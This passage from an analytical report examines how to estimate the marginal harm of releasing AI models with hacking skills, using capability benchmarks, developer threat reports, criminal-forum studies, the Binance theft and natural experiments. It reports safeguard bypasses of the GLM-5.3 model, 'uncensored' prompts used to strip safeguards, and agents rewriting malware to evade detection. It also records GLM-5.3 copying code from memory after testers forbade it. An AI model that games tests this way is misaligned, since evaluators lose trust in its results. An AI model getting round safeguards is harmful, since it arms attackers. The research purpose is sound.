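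The marginal estimate depends on comparing gpt-oss with other open models, and this comparison errs on the side of caution. OpenAI gave its own model special training and left its rivals' models as they were, so gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than the scores suggest. But the absolute estimate could be too low, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each step is small, as in the earlier example of ten releases.

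### How far open models trail closed ones

A ten-point gap on a test is hard to interpret, so testers often convert it into time. They find the first closed model that scored as well as the open model, and count the months between the two release dates.

The British estimate of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks testing skills such as reverse engineering, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. AISI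 had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. But its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a short lag in time can accompany a wide gap in ability. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with points for partial progress. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, while Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced only two months before GLM-5.2 came out, earned 57.2%.

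Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had earlier reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2, which gives some idea of how much such scores can vary.) But ExploitBench gives points for partial progress, which is of little use to someone who needs a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

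Other estimates of the lag vary. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) assesses the same model for the research organisation Epoch AI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the firm Lyptus Research. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability instead of hacking.

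| Estimate | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
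| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The two figures for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, so the choice of tests matters. Epoch AI warns against confusing the ability to find a flaw in software with the ability to build an attack that exploits it. Z.ai's own scores, given in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 only in the second ability. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

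These estimates also cover only the past. AISI cautioned in July that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. By September, according to Anthropic, an open model, GLM-5.3, had caught up with it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, compares the two models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

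The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the results are compatible with Mythos Preview being anywhere from 3 points worse to 6 points better. This range is rough because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same 41 flaws as independent, which they are not. A second, internal test was harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos on 6%, and the open model Kimi K3 on none. The difference between four and six successes is too small to rank the top two, but this test and ExploitBench together suggest that GLM-5.3 could do things that earlier open models could not.

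Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking capability available to malicious users. That conclusion is reasonable if GLM-5.3 is compared with the models anyone could download in July, but it would not follow from a comparison with the best closed models, since by September Mythos Preview was five months old and others had overtaken it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a similar but not identical set.

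### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the precaution

As a precaution, Moonshot removed hacking material from the text Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from and from the exercises used in its later training. Moonshot then compared the model with a nearly identical one trained without this precaution. The removal doubled the share of problems the model failed on Moonshot's test, from 9.5% to 19.0%, which lowered its success rate by about a tenth.

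Because the two versions were so alike, comparing them gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different companies' models. But that evidence is about whether to filter the training data. The decision whether to release a model depends more on how it compares with earlier ones, and even the filtered model outperformed its predecessor, as The Indian Express reports.

The scores also come from the model as Moonshot released it. A test like OpenAI's would have involved retraining it on hacking material and measuring it again. Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences for open weights, because users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, but they add that a user can still give the model the missing information at the time of use. Light filtering may have very little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets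 for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with a model trained on the full datasets.

### How many months of harm to count

The lag matters to an estimate of marginal harm because a release may only bring forward something that was coming anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model leads to ten extra intrusions a month for five years, or 600 in all. If another company would have published an equivalent model four months later, 560 of the 600 would have happened regardless. The release is responsible for the first four months, or 40 intrusions. In general, if h(t) is the extra harm per month and an equivalent model would have arrived after L months,

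marginal harm = the sum of h(t) from month 0 to month L.

The right value of L depends on who is deciding. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, L would have been the gap between closed and open models, and GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. For Z.ai, deciding whether to publish GLM-5.3, L was the time until the next *open* model of similar ability. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the higher ExploitBench score in the IT之家 figures cited earlier, within about three months. On the invented figures, Z.ai would be responsible for at most 30 intrusions.

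This reasoning assumes that the second model would have arrived on the same date either way, but developers build on each other's releases. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, another US developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a new model. The Decoder names distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a possible explanation for the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models. If Moonshot did rely on distillation, its timetable depended partly on what other companies had released, including closed models.

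In the example, suppose the second company finished in four months only because of the first release, and would otherwise have taken ten. An analyst who sets L to the observed four months will count 40 intrusions, when the right number is 100. The release may also speed up later models. If it brings forward each of the next five models by a month, and each of these adds ten intrusions a month, that is another 50 intrusions.

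*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the design. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another well-equipped team could have tried the same thing. That shortens L for GLM-5.3 and makes its release look less harmful. But the June release of GLM-5.2 caused this shortening, so part of the harm belongs in that model's estimate. These cases show that releases help other developers, but not how many months they save, which the calculation requires.

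Harm may also be uneven over time. Suppose the same 600 intrusions come in a burst, with half in the first four months, before administrators have repaired the most exposed systems. If administrators would make those repairs during a four-month delay, the delay prevents 300 intrusions, compared with 40 in the steady case. If they would wait for the attacks to start before making repairs, the burst happens four months later and the delay prevents almost no intrusions.

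So the estimate depends less on the length of the lag than on what defenders do with it. Some evidence suggests that they used the time before GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the number of repairs would be a better measure.

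### What the scores leave out

If a new model can do nothing that existing open models can't, releasing it can hardly raise an attacker's chance of success. In this sense, capability scores set an upper limit on what a release could add, but that limit will be too low if testers don't get the model's best performance. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder reports that this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model was allowed five times as much computing. AISI did not tune the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Scores can also be too high. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after its testers had forbidden this, which gave it correct answers it had not worked out.

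Most of the testers had a stake in the results. OpenAI and Moonshot tested models they wanted to release. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it tested a competitor's model and found it dangerous. Tse and colleagues, some of whom are from Z.ai, proposed a framework in which the added risk is minimal when an open model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. AISI and CAISI have no models to sell, although CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI. Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 deserve more weight because they broadly match CAISI's.

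Two models with the same score can still differ in price, which may change how many people try an attack. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought needing so many attempts might be acceptable to a well-funded group looking for flaws in public code, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

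Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten attempts on a test network that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and whose builders had included a path for the attacker to find. Such tests also involve no one who has to decide to commit a crime and no victim who loses money. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as "Black October". GLM-5.3's scores could show that the model was able to find and exploit such flaws, but not whether anyone had used it to do so.

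## Records of misuse

Developers, security firms, police forces and academics keep records of actual misuse. These records cover part of H₁, the harm with AI available, but none of H₀, the harm without it. They can show that people misuse AI in a particular way, and often how they do it. To estimate how much harm AI added, an analyst still has to judge what the same people would have done without it.

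Estimates of the harm from AI-enabled fraud depend heavily on how much victims would have lost without AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud, with over $893 million in reported losses. If victims would have lost 90% of that money anyway, AI added about $89 million, but if they would have lost only 30%, it added about $625 million. The totals aren't enough to determine the share, and they leave out victims who never reported the fraud or never realised that AI was writing to them.

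### Threat reports from developers

The developer of a closed model can often see what its users asked for and what the model did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, a Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until they no longer detected it.

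Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as how much more harm the attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. This is the same as marginal harm. Anthropic's investigators could observe only what the attackers did with AI, so their conclusion that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert estimate of what would have happened without AI. The estimate is plausible for the lone operators they describe. For ShinyHunters, a comparison with the collective's own earlier thefts would be more convincing.

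The same report covers five cases of research that could support biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One scientist, in a country where Anthropic offers no service, spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the scientist used weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. That probably saved weeks of writing, but a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities could have written the application itself.

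Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked researchers with dual-use projects routinely evade its controls, but says the cases are not evidence that Claude is making biological attacks imminent. This is a fair reading. Unlike a laboratory trial, the cases provide good evidence that such researchers want to use the models, but they are weak evidence of uplift.

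Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had seen. Separately, Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample is broader, but it includes only people who got caught. Suppose 900 amateurs and 100 skilled criminals misuse a service, and monitoring catches 40% of the amateurs and 5% of the skilled criminals. The developer then bans 360 amateurs and five skilled criminals. Skilled criminals make up 10% of the misusers but only 1.4% of the bans. If they do most of the damage, a study of banned accounts will miss most of it.

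Trends in bans are just as hard to interpret. If monitoring improves from catching a fifth of misusers to two-fifths, bans double even though misuse hasn't changed.

### Models that nobody watches

Refusals and bans also push people towards services with less monitoring. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Its developers used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developers were back within days. If half of the people misusing a service switch to another model, the first service's recorded misuse will fall by half, but the harm may stay the same.

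Developers have no usage records for downloaded models, so the nearest substitute is a scan of the internet. For the study *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines. Over 293 days, they found Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, on 175,108 machines in 130 countries. At least 201 of these, about one in 870, used standard "uncensored" prompts meant to remove the model's safeguards.

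The scan recorded no crimes, so the 201 should not be read as a count of criminals. Some owners may simply want a model that refuses less. The figure is also a minimum, because the scan found only the prompts that machines disclosed. A bigger gap is that, by default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan cannot detect criminals who keep that setting. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the scan is a poor guide to how people use the most capable open-weight models.

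Criminals who lack hardware could use the exposed machines the scan found, because strangers can send work to them while the owners pay for the electricity. Nearly half of the machines offered models that could run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS measured how many machines were open to this abuse, but not how many criminals used them.

### What criminals tell each other

Records from criminal forums include people who use any kind of model. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude". They found 97,895 discussion threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them by hand.

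A small open-weight model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads as relevant to AI-assisted coding, and the other 600 came from random samples. Hughes and colleagues found that the model's selection alone would have been wholly misleading, because it overrepresented coding and missed uses that were far more common.

Criminals commonly used AI for spam websites, social media bots, romance scams and similar schemes, which they had already automated heavily before language models. The researchers saw no credible account of AI finding a new vulnerability. Forum members who could already program saved some time, while beginners got little from AI and kept using scripts that others had written. From late 2024, members complained that tricks for getting past the safeguards of closed models stopped working within days, and that the open models they could run themselves were slower and worse. In data up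 to July 2026, the one big change was that members adopted Claude for coding en masse from January. They used it mostly for generic software work, and beginners still struggled.

The conclusion that AI has not transformed hacking depends partly on what forum members did not discuss. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people might keep a valuable method to themselves, but they would then expect others to sell tools or guides based on it, and they found no such market. This argument is reasonable for forum crime, where members make money by selling to each other, but weaker where a legitimate product already does the job. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally recommended ordinary commercial agents, so no market for these bots developed despite the demand. The data also come from open forums, which exclude invitation-only groups and state hackers,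 and they end a month before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of illicit AI services, which would not depend on members' accounts of their own success. The price should stay high if safeguards work, and a fall would suggest that they were getting easier to avoid. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person.

Sundriyal and colleagues describe rapid but uneven adoption of AI on Dread, a large dark-web forum. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities, up to January 2026. AI came up often where members shared hacking skills, stolen data and fraud techniques, but rarely where they discussed forging documents, defrauding banks or laundering money. AI may therefore help more with preparing a fraud than with carrying it out. However, only about 9% of the posts and comments came from the communities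 with little AI discussion, and someone who uses AI to deceive victims has little reason to mention it in a forum about money laundering.

### Worse attacks and faster ones

Security firms see attacks as they reach customers, and their accounts of AI's effect differ. Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the firm Proofpoint, argued in November 2026 that AI had in many cases made attacks less effective. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports several of her examples. A group that Proofpoint calls TA4903 used to send convincing emails impersonating US government bodies. Since the group adopted AI, the text of its emails often does not match the subject line or attachment, and is sometimes missing. In another case, first seen in August, attackers used language models to write an attack on a web browser from the notes published with a software patch. The attack often malfunctioned, and it produced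 so much conspicuous activity that defenders could easily identify it.

Other firms emphasise the speed of attacks. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. Some of it found that attackers took less than 30 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered, a measure known as breakout time. Attackers still got in mainly through phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured systems.

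Larson accepts that AI adds speed and scale, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a gang sends 1,000 good emails and 2% of them work, it gets 20 victims. If AI lets it send 5,000 worse emails and 0.6% work, it gets 30.

Both kinds of evidence have limits. A collection of attacks known to involve AI will contain too many failures, because mistakes often reveal that an attacker used AI, while an AI-written email without mistakes looks like any other email. Breakout times can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a better supply of stolen passwords. A faster intruder also does more harm only if defenders would have reacted in the time saved, so cutting an intrusion from two hours to 25 minutes makes little difference at a company that takes a week to notice.

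Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments with AI as a major phenomenon. Larson's account goes against that incentive, although a firm that sells familiar defences also benefits from the message that they still work.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The next day, The National published *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), but the article reported no evidence that the hackers had used AI. Four days later, Binance stated in an incident report that AI had played a part.

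The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes how the theft happened. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they posed as recruiters and tricked a second employee into downloading a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines, one of which had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a program that launched the theft.

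The hackers used AI, but it is much less clear that the attack succeeded because of it. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, listed five other elements that needed no language model: the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions. In The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX made a similar point about the fake interview, a technique he said experts had warned about for years.

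Segal's list shows that the rest of the attack was conventional, but not that the attackers could have managed without the AI tool. They already controlled a computer inside the company and might have reached the other two machines another way. The tool added an expected $0.63 billion to the theft if they had a 90% chance of doing so, and $3.15 billion if they had a 50% chance. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of them using similar tactics, which suggests such attacks usually fail there, but the count doesn't show how far any of them got or whether an AI tool would have changed the outcome.

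Suppose instead that the theft would have failed if any one of Segal's five elements or the AI tool had been missing. Each of the six then has a marginal harm of $6.3 billion, for a total of $37.8 billion, six times what the hackers took. The total is too high because all six were necessary, whereas the marginal harms in the asbestos example added up to zero. An investigator could correctly say that AI made the difference, but could say the same of the fake recruiter.

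The AI tool also belonged to the victim. Even if it was essential, the loss is evidence about the danger of giving AI tools access to a company's internal systems, not about the danger of releasing a model with hacking skills, because withholding such a model from criminals would not have removed Binance's own tool. Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao nevertheless drew a broader lesson in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, warning that AI can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could. That may well be true, but none of the steps described above involved finding a flaw in code.

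Claims like these can end up in the data that researchers count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), bases its classification on an article that linked AI tools to easier, cheaper hacking and large losses. Counts of such entries therefore partly reflect what journalists chose to write about. Counts can also rise because people are looking harder, which could also help explain the surge in disclosed software vulnerabilities in October 2026.

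### What four quiet years can prove

For the most extreme harms, such as an engineered epidemic, there may be no events to count. In the four years after ChatGPT's release, no AI-assisted disaster of that kind came to light. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out what such a quiet period can rule out. If disasters occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

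e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

With T = 4, the bound is 0.75 disasters a year, or three every four years. Four years without a disaster can't rule out any rate below that bound, though it doesn't make a rate that high likely.

If a type of disaster is rare, a few years without one are weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Suppose the rate before AI was one disaster a century, and someone claims that AI has tripled it. The chance of four years without a disaster is 96% at the old rate and 89% at the tripled rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after those four years, give the old rate a probability of 52%. Ruling out the tripled rate at the 95% level would take a century without a disaster.

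The calculation also assumes that all four years were equally dangerous, but the chatbots of 2022 could do far less than the models of 2026. For a model that has been public for four months, the bound is nine disasters a year. Investigators might fail to recognise a disaster as deliberate. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a virus that circulates naturally, would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. If investigators recognised only half of deliberate disasters, the four-year bound would double to 1.5 a year.

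Earlier steps towards a disaster are more common than disasters, so analysts can learn about them sooner. Anthropic's search found about 35 research projects in one month. To turn such a count into a rate of attacks, an analyst needs to know what share of projects lead to an attack. If these 35 were typical and none of them led to an attack, the share could still be as high as about 3/35, or 9%, by the rule of three.

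## Natural experiments in access to AI

Misuse records are more useful for estimating marginal harm when researchers can compare them with records from a time or place without the capability. An outside decision sometimes makes this possible, such as when a regulator blocks a chatbot in one country or a developer publishes a model's weights on a known date. Such a change is a *natural experiment* if researchers did not arrange it but can analyse it much as they would a trial. Unlike a laboratory trial, it can show how many people attempt a crime and how defenders respond.

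There is little published evidence from natural experiments in access to AI. One study estimates how reported cybercrime changed after ChatGPT's release, but it has no comparison group. A better-designed study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT measured programmers' work, not harm. Three other changes in access are only candidates for such a study: the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the restriction of Grok's image tools in January 2026.

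### Extending the old trend

The simplest design is an *interrupted time series*, which needs only one series of counts, such as attacks per week. The researcher fits a trend to the counts from before the change, extends it past the date of the change, and subtracts it from what happened. The extended trend stands in for H₀, the harm without the capability. In practice, researchers usually fit everything at once:

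Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the count in week t, t₀ is the week of the change, and Dₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The old trend starts at β₀ and grows by β₁ a week. The sudden jump is β₂, the change in weekly growth is β₃, and εₜ is random variation. The estimated effect s weeks after the change is therefore β₂ + β₃s.

The design assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Its estimate is wrong if something else happened at about the same time, if the trend was about to change anyway, or if people started counting differently.

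Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this design to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used data from AbuseIPDB, a site where administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks and spam. Weekly reports there jumped by 1.12 million (95% interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), to about a quarter above the earlier trend. They also used data from Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. Weekly reports there jumped by 722, or about three-quarters.

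After a jump of 1.12 million reports, the AbuseIPDB series declines by 16,670 reports every week. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial, but by the end of the data, 47 weeks later, it adds up to about 780,000 reports, which would cancel 70% of the jump. The decline could itself be due to chance, so the series doesn't settle whether the rise lasted.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jump. To raise scam reports by three-quarters, criminals would have had to learn to use a new chatbot and apply it to scams almost immediately. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month, which left many customers trying to recover their money and gave scammers an obvious opportunity. Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and still found a jump of 700 reports a week, but the price is a poor measure of how many people were trying to recover money. They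 advise caution about causes and mention that a control series would strengthen such an analysis, though they did not use one. Hughes and colleagues, who studied criminals' own discussions, found no widespread disruption. The data do show a jump, but its timing alone is not enough to attribute it to ChatGPT.

### Subtracting a comparison group

A second data series can account for events that affect everyone. In a *difference-in-differences* analysis, the researcher measures the change in a group exposed to the release and subtracts the change over the same period in an unexposed group. The table gives invented monthly counts of flaws that attackers exploited.

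| | Before | After | Change | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed software | 40 | 70 | +30 | 1.75 |
| Unexposed software | 20 | 35 | +15 | 1.75 |

The effect is (70 − 40) − (35 − 20) = 15 flaws a month in absolute terms, but zero in proportional terms, because both counts rose by 75%.

The design assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the release. The two answers differ because "equally" can mean by the same number of flaws or by the same percentage. With the same number, exposed software would have gone from 40 flaws to 55 without the release. With the same percentage, it would have reached 70 anyway. These assumptions can't both be true when the groups start at different levels and the unexposed count changes.

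Earlier data can help to choose between comparing absolute changes and comparing proportional ones. If the counts had risen from 32 to 40 in one group and from 16 to 20 in the other over the previous year, the increases would have been eight and four, but both groups would have grown by 25%. That would favour comparing proportions, though it wouldn't prove that choice right, since groups that moved together for years can still diverge for unrelated reasons. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can also choose whichever one gives the answer they want.

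### Who is left unexposed?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe each new open-weight model as "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". It is also uncontrolled in the statistical sense, because no country goes without the model and so none can serve as a control group. Comparing countries with many downloads to countries with few would not help much either, because attackers work across borders and those in high-download countries may harm people in low-download ones.

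Some partial comparison groups remain, such as fraud in languages that a model writes badly. But exposure depends on how much the model improves on the tools criminals already had in each language, so ranking languages by how well the model writes them can easily reverse the true order. Plenty of criminals could already write convincing English, so a model that writes merely passable Finnish might change more for people in Finland than for people in Britain.

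Another comparison is between different kinds of target. According to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026), the security firm Kaspersky found that the number of users who encountered exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, rose by 21% on Windows and 37% on Linux between the second and third quarters of 2026. If AI helped attackers only against Linux, dividing 1.37 by 1.21 would give an estimate that AI increased the number of Linux users who encountered exploits by 13%. But attackers can use AI against both systems, and this comparison leaves out any increase that AI caused in both.

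Substitution causes the opposite error. Suppose attackers have a fixed amount of time and a new model makes some software easier to attack, so they move ten attacks a month from unexposed software to exposed software. Monthly attacks on exposed software rise from 40 to 50, and those on unexposed software fall from 20 to 10. The total is still 60, but the difference-in-differences estimate is 20 extra attacks a month.

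A third option is to use crime that AI can't help with much as the comparison. Of the more than 1,000 mentions of AI that Sundriyal and colleagues found on Dread, only eight were in the communities concerned with two stages of crime, carrying out frauds and extracting the money. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release for one stage and 27 months after for the other. Money laundering is therefore a candidate for comparison with data theft, but the two are linked, because criminals launder what they steal. If AI raises theft by 20% and laundering grows with it, subtracting the growth in laundering will remove the effect from the estimate. Burglary is less closely tied to data theft, but it also has much less in common with online fraud, so there is less reason to expect parallel trends.

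### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April. Neighbouring countries kept access, which gave researchers a comparison group they usually lack.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Leaving out terms for weekdays and group trends, their model is

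Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ records whether user i produced anything on day t. The term αᵢ removes lasting differences between users, and λₜ removes anything that affected all four countries on the same day. Dᵢₜ is 1 for Italian users after the ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ban.

Overall, the ban made no detectable difference to output. On an average day 23.1% of users produced something, and the ban raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% interval about −0.9 to +2.1). Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, but can't rule out that it had distracted them.

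The researchers found no sign that Italian novices were already on a different trend before the ban, and no similar pattern when they pretended that it had started a week earlier or in the week before Easter 2022. Dropping any one of the comparison countries made little difference to the results. The evidence that the novices' quantity of output rose is still shaky, because the researchers tested many outcomes, and after they corrected for this, the p-values for the three measures of quantity were between 0.09 and 0.18. The improvement in quality remained clearly significant after the correction.

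An earlier version of the same work, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported nearly the opposite. It covered about 8,000 users and found that the ban halved the chance of publishing a finished software release for two working days. That result applied only to users who listed an employer or other organisation, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. The later paper replaces this version. The same two people studied the same ban on the same website, and it looked damaging or harmless depending on which users they included and how they measured output. A researcher studying harm would face at least as many choices, such as whether to measure attempted attacks, successful attacks or money lost.

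Many Italians also got round the ban. On the first working day, Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, was 52 percentage points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the ban. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot and Claude, remained available. If 30% of ChatGPT's users kept access and were otherwise typical, the measured effect would be 70% of the effect of losing access, so Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound.

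Many criminals already hide their location, so a ban that interrupts office workers might barely affect them. If so, a study that found no change in crime would show only that the ban had failed to cut off criminals' access. The effect on crime is also hard to measure because crime statistics mostly count victims by where they live, whereas GitHub records can be sorted by the programmer's country. If attackers in Italy carried out 4% of attacks on Italians and the ban halved their activity, the Italian count would fall by 2%.

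### The aftermath of GLM-5.3

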